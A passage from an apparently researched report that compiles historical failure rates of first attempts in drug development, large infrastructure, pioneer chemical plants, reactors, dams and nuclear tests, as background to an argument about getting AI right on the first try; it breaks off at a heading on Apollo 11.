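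Probably about 7% of attempts to treat a particular disease with a particular drug succeed, and perhaps 13% of drugs at large companies are eventually approved for at least one disease. Neither figure seems to have improved much. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 publications and found an average failure rate of about 90% in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. Biology has advanced a great deal since the 1960s, but companies have moved on to harder diseases, and a new drug now has to compete with the older ones.

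### Drugs found with AI

AI seems to have made new drugs more likely to pass Phase I, but not clearly more likely to work. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen drugs discovered with AI. Between 80% and 90% succeeded in Phase I, compared with about half of drugs historically. In Phase II the success rate was about 40%, which ProMarket calls ordinary, although it is higher than Chancellor's 28%. With so few drugs, it is hard to tell whether AI improved the Phase II rate. Four successes in ten, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 70%.

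*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for the pattern. Phase I mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether the body absorbs and tolerates it, and AI is good at designing molecules. Phase II tests the theory of the disease, and if blocking a certain protein does not help patients, even a perfectly designed blocker will fail.

Roland found a similar pattern in a small set of programmes at young companies, after confirming that each had used AI. The programmes passed Phase I 75% of the time and did about as well as comparable programmes in Phase II. Too few had finished Phase III to judge their success rate there. If drugs found with AI pass Phase I at that rate and then match Chancellor's averages, their likelihood of approval is 0.75 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918, or 10.6%. That would be a valuable improvement on 6.7%, but almost nine in ten of these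 drugs would still fail.

No drug discovered by AI had full FDA approval by November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib. The FDA should decide on it in early 2027, but its discoverers also used physics simulations, so people disagree about whether AI discovered it. Good average results in Phase I do not rule out serious harm. IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger halted development of its drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after the treatment killed two patients.

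### Failing to help and doing harm

A drug that does not work is a level 2 failure, and one that seriously injures someone is level 4. Volunteers and patients count as outsiders here because they had no part in making the drug, although volunteers, like test pilots, agreed to the risk.

Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of failures to biological causes, mostly poor efficacy or safety concerns, and the rest to commercial and other reasons. Several of them work for organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, so they have an interest in showing that animal tests predict poorly, but they registered their methods in advance. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* cites a study of 640 new treatments in late-stage (Phase III) trials. It found that 54% failed, and that nearly 57% of the failures were for inadequate efficacy. Even a failure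 for safety reasons may not have hurt anyone badly, since a company can stop a trial over a worrying blood test.

Drugs dropped for commercial reasons may not have failed in the engineering sense. A company might abandon a promising medicine, for example, because a rival's is better.

Many of the biological failures happen because results in animals transfer poorly to people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review of treatments for acute injuries, found clear outcomes for 83 drugs that had gone from rodent studies to human trials. Regulators had approved only seven of them for the condition studied in rodents, four of those with caveats. Chip designers can simulate a circuit before building it, but drug developers have no comparable model of the human body, and mice are a poor substitute.

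### Harm in early trials

Healthy volunteers in Phase I trials rarely suffer serious harm. *Quantifying the risks of non-oncology phase I research in healthy volunteers* (Emanuel et al., 2015) reports 34 serious adverse events among 11,028 people who took a study drug in Pfizer's Phase I trials, or 0.31%. Nobody died, and the drugs caused only some of the 34 events. Many of these trials tested drugs that people had already taken, so the rate for first-in-human trials could be higher.

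Data on first-in-human trials alone are scarcer. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* (Jung, Braun and Wensing, 2020) pooled such trials from one department at Bayer between 2006 and 2019, and only 370 men had received a drug. If one in 200 people given a drug were seriously harmed, a group of 370 would still have a 16% chance of containing no cases.

Cancer trials are more dangerous, because dying patients may accept a toxic drug that healthy people would not. *Risks and Benefits of Phase 1 Oncology Trials* (Horstmann et al., 2005) found that toxic effects killed about 0.5% of nearly 12,000 participants. That is a level 4 rate per participant, and the rate per drug must be higher, since each trial has many participants.

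### TGN1412

The best-known disaster in a first-in-human trial happened at Northwick Park Hospital in London on 13 March 2006. Six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero had designed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, the men received the injections at about the same time, and all six were in intensive care within 16 hours. They survived, but *Living in LALA land?* reports that some had permanent injuries.

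The drug acted on T cells, which help direct the immune system. A T cell normally needs two signals before it attacks, one from recognising a target and another through a receptor called CD28. TGN1412 stimulated CD28 so strongly that it could activate T cells almost by itself. In mice, this mainly increased the number of regulatory T cells, which calm the immune system. Monkeys had no obvious severe reactions, and the men's starting dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated.

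In the men, the drug caused a *cytokine storm*, a flood of the chemical signals that immune cells use to recruit each other. Some scientists suspected that CD28 was slightly different in monkeys, but *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the part of the receptor outside the cell was identical to the human one in all 25 monkeys whose CD28 gene was sequenced.

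*Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* dates the probable explanation to 2010. Human effector memory T cells carry CD28, and TGN1412 activated them. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that the same cells in the monkeys lack the receptor, so the drug could not activate them. The monkeys did have the receptor, but on other cells. As with the Ariane 5 software, the trusted component behaved as before, but its surroundings had changed.

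The tests had met the legal requirements, according to the official inquiry quoted in Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*. But they were not the best available. Within six months, government scientists had reproduced the reaction in human cells in a laboratory. *TGN1412* notes that the monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, which was a faint warning.

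The inquiry made 22 recommendations. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* lists several, including giving the drug to one volunteer at a time, consulting outside experts and using more kinds of evidence to choose the dose. A European guideline that followed in 2007 called for developers of high-risk drugs to consider the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans, as well as the largest dose that seemed safe in animals.

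Dosing people one at a time helps most when a harm is common and appears quickly. If a drug would injure all six people in a trial, stopping after the first injury means one person is hurt instead of all six. If it injures one person in ten at random, the expected number of injuries among six people falls only from 0.6 to 0.47. And if the injury takes a week to appear, all six may have taken the drug by then.

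### BIA 10-2474

Ten years later, these safeguards failed to prevent a slower reaction to BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial. The drug blocked an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like chemicals, and Bial hoped it would relieve pain. Tests in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had not predicted the brain damage that followed, and other companies had tested drugs that targeted the same enzyme without such harm.

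The trial, at a clinic in Rennes, France, raised the dose in steps. Volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg and daily doses of up to 20 mg for ten days, with no serious harm. In January 2016, six men began taking 50 mg a day. One fell ill on the fifth day and went to hospital, and the clinic gave the other five their next dose the following morning. The first man died a week after falling ill, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms.

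A French expert committee concluded that the drug had probably affected something other than the enzyme it was meant to block. It also criticised the jump from 20 mg to 50 mg, because much smaller doses already blocked the enzyme almost completely. The higher dose could therefore cause new side effects while adding little benefit.

The step-by-step design limited the harm to one group of six but did not prevent a death. The earlier single doses of 100 mg were falsely reassuring, because a dose that is safe once can be dangerous when repeated. Staff also had a warning on the fifth evening but did not act on it in time. The European regulator revised its guideline in 2017 to cover repeated doses more fully, with limits on the highest dose and a review of the results before each increase. *Who is a 'healthy subject'?* explains that a trial's plan must now include rules for when doctors would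 stop treating one person, one group or everybody.

Both trials tested a new drug in humans for the first time, and both were level 4 failures. They are famous partly because such failures are rare, so the Pfizer figures are a better guide to the typical risk.

### After approval

Strictly speaking, a drug's first attempt begins when doctors start prescribing it. More than 90% of programmes end before then, so the likelihood of approval mostly measures how many candidates developers reject during testing.

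Approved drugs do much better. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of almost 12 years. Companies withdrew three of them (1.4%, with an interval from 0.4% to 3.6%) for safety reasons. In total, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one withdrawal, new warning of the most serious kind or other official safety alert. Such a warning can follow deaths or only a suspicion of risk, so 32% is too high an estimate of level 4 failures. Counting only withdrawals gives too low an estimate, because doctors keep using many drugs that harm some patients but help more.

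Trials miss rare harms because even Phase III trials are small. If a drug seriously injures one person in 5,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 55% chance of injuring none of them. If a million people then take it, about 200 will be seriously injured.

A drug's harm can also be hard to notice when the drug causes a disease that is already common. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), which went on sale in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks in users, many of whom were already at risk of one. Its maker withdrew it in 2004. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated in The Lancet that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Drug trials limit how many people early failures harm, but a fault missed in trials can reach millions of people before anyone notices.

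### What a 93% failure rate measures

Of 1,000 programmes that enter human trials, about 933 fail. If the share of approved drugs with later problems stays the same, about 21 of the other 67 will get a serious warning or alert, and about one will leave the market for safety reasons. The 93% is therefore mainly a level 2 rate, and it also includes many drugs that companies dropped for business reasons. Using it as the chance of disaster from a new technology would count drugs that have no effect the same as drugs that kill.

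The approval rate is also a poor measure of how well people do when they have to succeed. Drug companies test many candidates and expect most to fail. A company with 20 independent programmes, each with a 6.7% chance of approval, has about a 75% chance of at least one approval. Chancellor argues that stopping a weak drug early deserves celebration, and that if every programme succeeded, the industry would produce only copies of existing drugs. More selective developers can do better. Filipova and colleagues found that 78% of AstraZeneca's candidates failed between 2012 and 2016, compared with around 90% in most estimates for the industry.

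The more relevant evidence for the argument about AI is that animal tests predicted human reactions badly, and that small first doses limited the resulting harm to a few people. An AI developer could use the same safeguard only if a powerful system had some equivalent of a small first dose.

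## Large infrastructure and first-of-a-kind plants

Builders cannot introduce a bridge to the public gradually, but most bridges, dams and tunnels work from the day they open. Many cost far more than promised. The most quoted failure rate for large projects, 99.5%, covers missed budgets, deadlines and forecasts, and has little to do with collapse. Factories and power stations that use a new process have a worse operating record, and many run well below capacity in their first year.

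### Budgets, schedules and benefits

The 99.5% comes from *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), a book by Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, and Dan Gardner. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have built a database of more than 16,000 projects. Nearly 48% of the projects finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the expected benefits. This standard is severe because, as in the CHAOS reports on software, a project that opens a month late fails to meet it.

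The newest cost figures are from Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*. They compared the inflation-adjusted final cost of 11,011 projects with the estimate at the final decision to invest. About 51% went over budget. The table shows ten of their 23 project types.

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
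| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Bridges | 61 | 26% | 21% |
| Tunnels | 69 | 36% | 28% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Almost half of the projects in the database are IT projects, so conclusions about "big projects" drawn from the whole database are largely about software. The 5,651 non-IT projects had an average overrun of about 31%.

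The Olympic Games have the most consistent record of cost overruns, though the events still took place. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg) found that all 23 Games with usable data went over budget, by 159% on average and by 720% in Montreal in 1976.

Averages don't show how bad the worst projects are. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a curve to the combined overruns of 19 of the 23 project types. On this curve, the chance that a project costs more than *x* times its estimate is proportional to *x*^(−0.97). Doubling *x* cuts the chance only by about half, so if 4% of projects cost over four times their estimate, about 2% cost over eight times. A curve that falls this slowly has no finite average, so the average of any sample depends heavily on whether it includes an extreme overrun.

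For the other four types (solar and wind farms, power lines and pipelines), the exponent is −2.63, so doubling *x* cuts the chance to about a sixth. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain this by modularity, since builders of a solar farm install the same panel thousands of times. The explanation is plausible because almost none of those installations is a first attempt. But they classed these four types as modular after seeing in the ranking that they had the smallest overruns, so their significance test exaggerates the strength of the evidence.

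### Disputes about the figures

The size of a cost overrun depends on which estimate the analyst compares it with. Suppose planners first expect a road to cost 100, raise the estimate to 140 by the time the government approves it, and the road ends up costing 150. The overrun is 50% measured from the first estimate and about 7% measured from the estimate at approval.

*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) tracked the road and railway projects in Sweden's national transport plans from 2010 to 2022, so its sample doesn't favor notorious projects. Estimates rose by 28% on average when projects moved from early to late planning, but final costs were only 7% above the estimate at the go-ahead. A minority of projects with very large increases accounted for most of the rise.

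Flyvbjerg measures cost overruns from the estimate at the decision to build. Two of his critics, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, think overruns should be measured from the contract price, which is set later and usually gives a smaller figure. They also dispute the causes. According to TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, they divide researchers into "evolutionists", who think costs grow because projects change between conception and completion, and "psycho-strategists" such as Flyvbjerg, who blame optimism and deliberate underestimation. Love and Lavagnon Ika, another project management researcher, have argued that there is little evidence for Flyvbjerg's explanation. When a project changes, for example because the owner adds a second platform to a station halfway through construction, the extra cost is weak evidence of how well the engineers predicted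 the cost of the original design.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) point out in *Optimism bias in project appraisal* that overruns can appear even when every estimate is honest. Suppose two tunnels would each really cost £100 million, and their estimates are independent and equally likely to be £80 million or £120 million. A government that builds whichever tunnel looks cheaper will choose one estimated at £80 million three times out of four. The chosen tunnel's estimate therefore averages £90 million, which is £10 million below its real cost.

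The sample may also understate overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues include only projects with good written records, and they suspect that organisations that keep such records also manage projects better than most. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the database is not freely accessible, as Välilä (2024) notes in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*.

Välilä's main objection concerns benefits. In the published analyses of transport projects, "benefits" means the number of vehicles or passengers in the first year, so a railway that fills up slowly over a decade looks like a failure. Data on benefits are also much scarcer than data on costs. Reason Foundation's *Examining the causes of cost overruns on rail and road projects* lists averages from an earlier version of the database: bridges had 96% of the forecast traffic (26 projects), tunnels 81%,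 rail 66% and rapid bus lines 42% (four projects). According to ENR's *Study*, benefits exceeded the forecast by enough to outweigh the cost overrun in about a fifth of cases, including Denmark's Great Belt bridge.

None of these disputes would turn 0.5% into a high success rate, but they matter when the figure is used as evidence about first attempts, because it mixes errors of prediction with changes of plan and most of the projects were not especially novel.

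### How often structures fail

Cost overruns and low ridership are at most level 2 on the severity scale, a missed objective. Structural failures are usually level 3 or 4, and they are much rarer.

The International Commission on Large Dams reported in 1995 that about 2.2% of large dams built before 1950 had failed, but fewer than 0.5% of those built since. Foster, Fell and Spannagle (2000) found that about 1.2% of some 11,000 large embankment dams, which are made of earth or rock, had failed by 1986. Both sources count failures over each dam's whole life to date. By comparison, 37% of the hydroelectric dams in Flyvbjerg's database went more than 50% over budget.

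Cook (2014) estimated that about one in every 4,700 American bridges collapses each year. At that rate, roughly 0.1% would collapse within five years. The estimate covers bridges of all ages, so it is only a rough guide to new ones, but a new bridge is clearly far more likely to cost 50% more than planned (21% in the table above) than to collapse.

### The RAND study of pioneer plants

A chemical plant can be structurally sound and still not work. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), published by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, is the most detailed study of this problem. The US Department of Energy was considering large subsidies for plants that would make fuel from coal and shale, and wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of their cost and performance. Too few such plants existed to study, so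 the researchers collected confidential data from 34 firms on 44 commercial plants in the United States and Canada that made chemicals, refined oil or processed minerals. Most used some technology that nobody had used commercially before.

Cost estimates made during research and development averaged only 49% of the final cost, although such estimates were usually expected to be accurate to within 40%. The average rose to 62%, 78% and then 83% as planning advanced, and reached 93% for the last estimates before completion. These figures exclude the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather, which together explained only about a quarter of the total shortfall.

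The output results come closer to testing whether first attempts work. Merrow and colleagues had production data for 43 plants, which produced about 40% of their design output in their first three months. That is understandable because new plants need time to start up, but the average was still only 72% in months 7 to 12. The usual minimum goal was 85%, and 22 of the 43 plants missed it (51%, with an interval from 37% to 66%). Nearly a quarter produced less than half their design output, and many of their owners permanently lowered their expectations and lost money.

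Novelty predicted these shortfalls well. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of their design output, and the 34 with at least one averaged 66%. But once Merrow and colleagues accounted for the number of new steps, neither the total number of steps nor the plant's size made a further difference. This is a useful correction to the first premise of the argument about AI, which is about systems that are both novel and complex, because novelty caused most of the shortfall in these plants.

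The best model of output used four features:

output = 85.8 − 9.7*n* + 0.33*b* − 4.1*w* − 17.9*s*

Output is a percentage of design capacity, *n* is the number of new steps, and *b* is the percentage of the plant's heat and mass balance equations that came from real data. These equations describe how much energy and material enter and leave each step, and engineers need them to size the equipment. When no earlier plant can supply the numbers, engineers have to calculate them from theory. *w* is a rating from 0 to 5 of how much trouble the developers had with waste, and *s* is 1 if the plant mainly handles solids and 0 otherwise.

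For a plant with two new steps, half its equations from earlier plants and a waste rating of 2, the formula gives about 75% of design output if the plant handles liquids or gases and 57% if it handles solids. Solids clog, stick and wear out equipment in ways that were hard to calculate. The 15 plants that handled solids averaged 49% of design output, and only two reached 85%.

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in output, which almost certainly overstates its accuracy. Merrow and colleagues chose its four variables from some 400 pieces of information about each plant because those four together best fit the 43 plants. Engineers supplied the waste ratings when they already knew how a plant had turned out. For an ideal plant, with no new steps and every equation known, the formula gives an output of 119%. The simple comparison between plants with and without new steps is more trustworthy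 than the exact coefficients.

Firms chose which plants to submit, and RAND asked for innovative ones, so the 51% applies to pioneer plants, not chemical plants in general. It is a level 2 rate, and the study did not measure accidents. The researchers expected second plants to do much better, provided their designers waited to see how the first one ran and resisted adding new improvements, but owners in a hurry often did neither.

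### First-of-a-kind reactors

Nuclear plants have the same problem on a larger scale, with an average cost overrun of 120% in Flyvbjerg's data and 102.5% in a separate Boston University study of energy projects. There is much less data on the first reactors of new designs. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes* separates them from later reactors so British planners can forecast each group from its own record, but its forecast of delays for first-of-a-kind reactors is based on five cases.

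Two large designs of the 2000s, the French-German EPR and the American AP1000, show what the delays look like.

| Reactor | Design | Construction began | Planned start | First supplied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | EPR | 2005 | 2009 | 2022 |
| Flamanville 3, France | EPR | 2007 | 2012 | 2024 |
| Taishan 1, China | EPR | 2009 | 2013 | 2018 |
| Sanmen 1, China | AP1000 | 2009 | 2013 | 2018 |
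| Vogtle 3, United States | AP1000 | 2013 | 2016 | 2023 |

Olkiluoto 3 was the first EPR to start construction, and its cost rose from about €3 billion to about €11 billion. It began regular production more than a year after it first supplied power, and in between, engineers found cracks in its water pumps. Taishan 1 was the first EPR to run. In 2021, its operator shut it down for about a year because some fuel rods were damaged. Both were level 2 failures, and none of the five reactors has harmed the public.

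Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, worked as planned in 1942, but some other early reactors did worse. An experimental reactor at Lucens, Switzerland, partly melted in January 1969, a year after it first produced electricity. The builders had prepared for an accident by putting it in a cavern, which contained most of the radioactive material. That preparation kept the failure at level 3, and nobody was hurt.

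### Dams at first filling

A dam's first real test comes when the reservoir behind it fills. Water pressure increases with depth, so the total force on each metre of the dam's width is proportional to the square of the depth. Water at half its full depth exerts a quarter of the full load, and the last tenth of the depth adds almost a fifth of it. Months of standing safely at low water are therefore weak evidence that a dam will hold when the reservoir is full.

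The International Commission on Large Dams found that about 70% of dam failures happened in the dam's first ten years, and that the first year was the most dangerous. Foster and his co-authors found that about two-thirds of failures from internal erosion, in which seeping water carries away material from inside the dam, happened during the reservoir's first filling or in the next five years.

Teton Dam in Idaho, a 93-metre embankment, failed on 5 June 1976 while its reservoir was filling for the first time. Workers saw muddy water leaking from the dam early that morning, and it collapsed just before noon, killing eleven people. Investigators concluded that water had flowed through cracked rock and eroded the fine soil in the dam's core. Engineers normally fill a reservoir slowly so they can stop if they see a leak, but that spring melting snow had raised the water by about a metre a day,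 roughly three times the usual limit. The main outlet, which could have let more water out, was not finished.

Dam engineers fill a new reservoir slowly for the same reason that drug trials start with a small dose. As in the drug trial at Rennes, this precaution works only if people can stop in time. The builders of Teton started filling the reservoir before they had the means to control the filling.

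A dam can also stand for years before it bears its full load. Malpasset, a thin concrete arch in the south of France, was complete in 1954, but its reservoir filled slowly and was not nearly full until heavy rain in late 1959. On 2 December, water pressure in the rock under one side pushed the foundation out of place, and the dam burst, killing more than 400 people. A year earlier, its four years without a failure could have been cited as evidence that it was safe. Teton and Malpasset were both level 4 failures, and both dams failed when they first came close to full load.

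### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl disaster took even longer to happen. The reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet type that had supplied electricity since 1973. By 1986 about 15 of them had run for a total of roughly 80 reactor-years. That record was much less reassuring than it looked. By the rule used earlier for the Space Shuttle's software, 80 reactor-years without an explosion supports 95% confidence only that the explosion rate is below 3/80, or about 4% per reactor per year.

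The RBMK design had two weaknesses that made each other worse. Graphite in the core slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, and the cooling water absorbs some of them. If the water boils away, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the power rises and boils more water. The control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow or stop the reaction, had sections of graphite below them. When a rod started down from its highest position, this graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, so an emergency shutdown could raise the power there for the first few seconds.

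Engineers knew about the problem with the rods from 1983 tests at another RBMK, at Ignalina in Lithuania. The designers told other plants and said they would make changes, but did not make them. According to a 1992 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, people apparently thought the effect would matter only in conditions that would never occur.

The 1986 Chernobyl explosions occurred during a safety test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. The reactor's power fell much lower than planned, and the operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to keep it running. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods went in together from the top and the power surged. Two workers died that night, and 28 plant staff and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. The authorities evacuated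 more than 100,000 people that year, and thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer.

The Chernobyl explosion was a level 4 failure, but an analyst who followed each new reactor type for its first ten years would have recorded no such failure for the RBMK. More than two years passed between the tests at Ignalina and the explosion, which gave people time to correct the problem. After the explosion, engineers changed the fuel and control rods in the remaining RBMKs, several of which ran for decades more.

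### Why structures are reliable

Bridges do well partly because engineers have learned from earlier collapses. When the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed under a train in 1879, killing everyone aboard, the inquiry found that its designer had made no special allowance for wind. British engineers then had to design for a fixed wind pressure. Design codes contain many rules like this, so the designer of an ordinary bridge today starts with lessons from earlier failures.

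Codes also require a margin of safety, and a fairly small margin can make failure much less likely. Suppose a beam's average strength is twice the average of the heaviest load it will carry, and the standard deviations of strength and load are 10% and 20% of their respective averages. In units of the average load, the gap between strength and load averages 1, with a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28. If both are normally distributed, the load exceeds the strength in about one case in 5,000. If the average strength is only 1.3 times the average load, the beam fails in about one case in ten.

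A strength calculation is reliable only if it includes the loads the structure will face. The American bridge code is meant to limit the chance of failure to roughly one in 5,000 over 75 years, but Cook's collapse rate is about 1.6% over the same period, some 80 times higher. Part of the difference is because many of the bridges are older than the code. More of it is probably because most collapses have causes outside the strength calculation, such as floods that wash away the ground under the foundations, or collisions with trucks and ships. London's Millennium Bridge swayed under a load that its designers had left out.

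The last reason is that most designs change slowly. A new road bridge usually resembles hundreds of others and carries similar loads. Bridges have been less reliable when designers moved away from what they knew. Sibly and Walker (1977) studied several famous collapses and found a common pattern. A type of bridge succeeded for years while engineers made it longer or more slender, until an effect that had never mattered before caused a collapse.

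The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State is the best-known example. Its deck was unusually narrow and shallow for its 853-metre span, but strong enough for the steady wind pressure its designers had calculated. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 68 km/h set the deck twisting until it tore apart. Nobody died, so the collapse was a level 3 failure. Designers of long bridges have tested models in wind tunnels ever since.

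## First attempts that worked, and the conditions they had

Some projects have gone much further beyond existing designs than the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did and still met their main technical objective on the first attempt. Six well-known examples are the first nuclear reactor, the first atomic bomb, the first crewed Moon landing, the first Space Shuttle flight, the Curiosity rover's landing on Mars and the unfolding of the Webb telescope. In most of these, something important went wrong or nearly did, and one harmed people outside the project.

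### Chicago Pile-1

In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the previous generation. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. Nobody had built a pile with *k* above 1 before.

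Fermi tested the materials before building the full pile. According to *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008), he measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell along a smaller stack. If it fell more slowly than leakage alone would explain, a large enough pile of the same material would sustain a reaction. A stack in March 1942 had a *k* of only about 0.87, partly because of impurities (*Piles of piles*, 2020). By August, purer uranium oxide had raised *k* to 1.04.

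The team also took measurements as the pile grew. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account, describes a quantity that would fall to zero when the pile reached critical size. The physicists plotted it against the number of layers and extended the line to predict which layer would make the pile critical. The pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required, so the calculated values of *k* had been too low. This error was dangerous because the pile could have become critical sooner than expected. It did no harm because the team checked every layer and kept cadmium strips in the pile, any one of which could stop the reaction by absorbing neutrons.

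Delayed neutrons gave them another safety margin. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium fission appear late, often by several seconds. While *k* exceeds 1 by less than that share, the reaction cannot grow without the late neutrons, so it grows slowly. Beyond that point, the number of neutrons would double in a small fraction of a second (*Critical Assemblies*, 2021). The pile's *k* was at most 1.0006, so it exceeded 1 by less than a tenth of that share. Smyth reports that with a control rod one centimetre past the critical position, the power took about four hours to double.

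The reactor had no shielding or cooling and stood in a crowded city. Official historians quoted in the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* called this a "gamble". On the morning of 2 December, an automatic rod slammed into the pile because its trigger was set too low, which was an error on the safe side. The physicist Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope that held an emergency rod. According to Argonne National Laboratory, he recalled feeling silly because everyone knew the science would be all right. They had good reason to be confident, based more on the measurements than on the original calculations.

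### Trinity and Castle Bravo

A bomb cannot approach full power gradually. The Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 used explosives to compress about 6 kg of plutonium, and almost everything about it was new. Preparations had begun in March 1944, according to *Trinity*, by the test's director, Bainbridge. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Age Begins 75 Years Ago* describes two rehearsals. In May the team set off about 100 tons of TNT to calibrate instruments and practise the timing. Two days before the test, they detonated a full-size copy of the bomb without its nuclear material.

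That second rehearsal seemed to show that the bomb would fail. The physicist Hans Bethe then worked out that the measurements could not have distinguished a good compression from a bad one. The real bomb caused another scare when it came partly loose and swayed as workers hoisted it up its tower, according to the Nuclear Museum.

The scientists ran a betting pool on the size of the explosion. I. I. Rabi won with a guess of 18,000 tons of TNT, which he picked only because others had taken all the low numbers (Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*). Later estimates ranged from about 18,000 to 21,000 tons, according to *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021).

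Trinity's builders had prepared better for a dud than for a large explosion. They made a 216-ton steel vessel to save the plutonium if the bomb failed, though they never used it. But the bomb's tower was too short to prevent heavy fallout from a blast that large (Los Alamos National Laboratory). The army did not evacuate people living downwind, and in 2020 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout had probably caused several hundred extra cancers. So the test met its objective but was also a level 4 failure.

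Nine years later, American physicists with far more experience made a worse mistake. They expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands, to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released about 15 million. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. A neutron hitting lithium-6 produces tritium, which fuses and releases energy. The designers assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons split it into helium, tritium and another neutron, so there was much more tritium to fuse.

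Castle Bravo was also level 4, because its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The United States had successfully tested a hydrogen device in 1952, but it used liquid deuterium, so the test provided no data on lithium.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the energy released might heat the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned. Bethe later said that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", and he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*).

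Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a fuller analysis in 1946. Such a fire can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The main loss is radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. When the physicists were unsure of a number, they chose the most dangerous plausible value. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they came close enough to touch, and that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV).

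Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6, according to the summary quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*. It reached that minimum at about 10 MeV, or over 100 billion degrees.

No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. To keep a reaction going, it would have to heat a sphere about 57 metres in radius, which contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so the nuclei alone would need 6 × 10³² MeV. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. The bomb would therefore need

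(6 × 10³²) / (5 × 10²⁶) ≈ 1.2 million kg

of plutonium, even if it all split and all its energy went into the air. That is 200,000 times as much as Trinity's core contained. In a larger volume of hot air, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would help to put the reaction out (Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

The factor of 1.6 is not very reassuring, since nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The three physicists admitted that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they called for further work. The factor of 200,000 is far more reassuring, because it leaves room for very large mistakes. An overlooked reaction was also less of a threat than at Castle Bravo, because the three physicists assumed that nearly every close collision released energy, whereas the bomb's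 designers had added up only the reactions they thought would matter. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood re-examined the question in 1979 and agreed that such a fire could not spread.

*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* cites this calculation as a precedent for establishing safety in advance. The precedent is real but rare. The physicists needed only an upper limit on one quantity, energy, which they could derive from well-tested laws without predicting the explosion in detail.

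### Apollo 11

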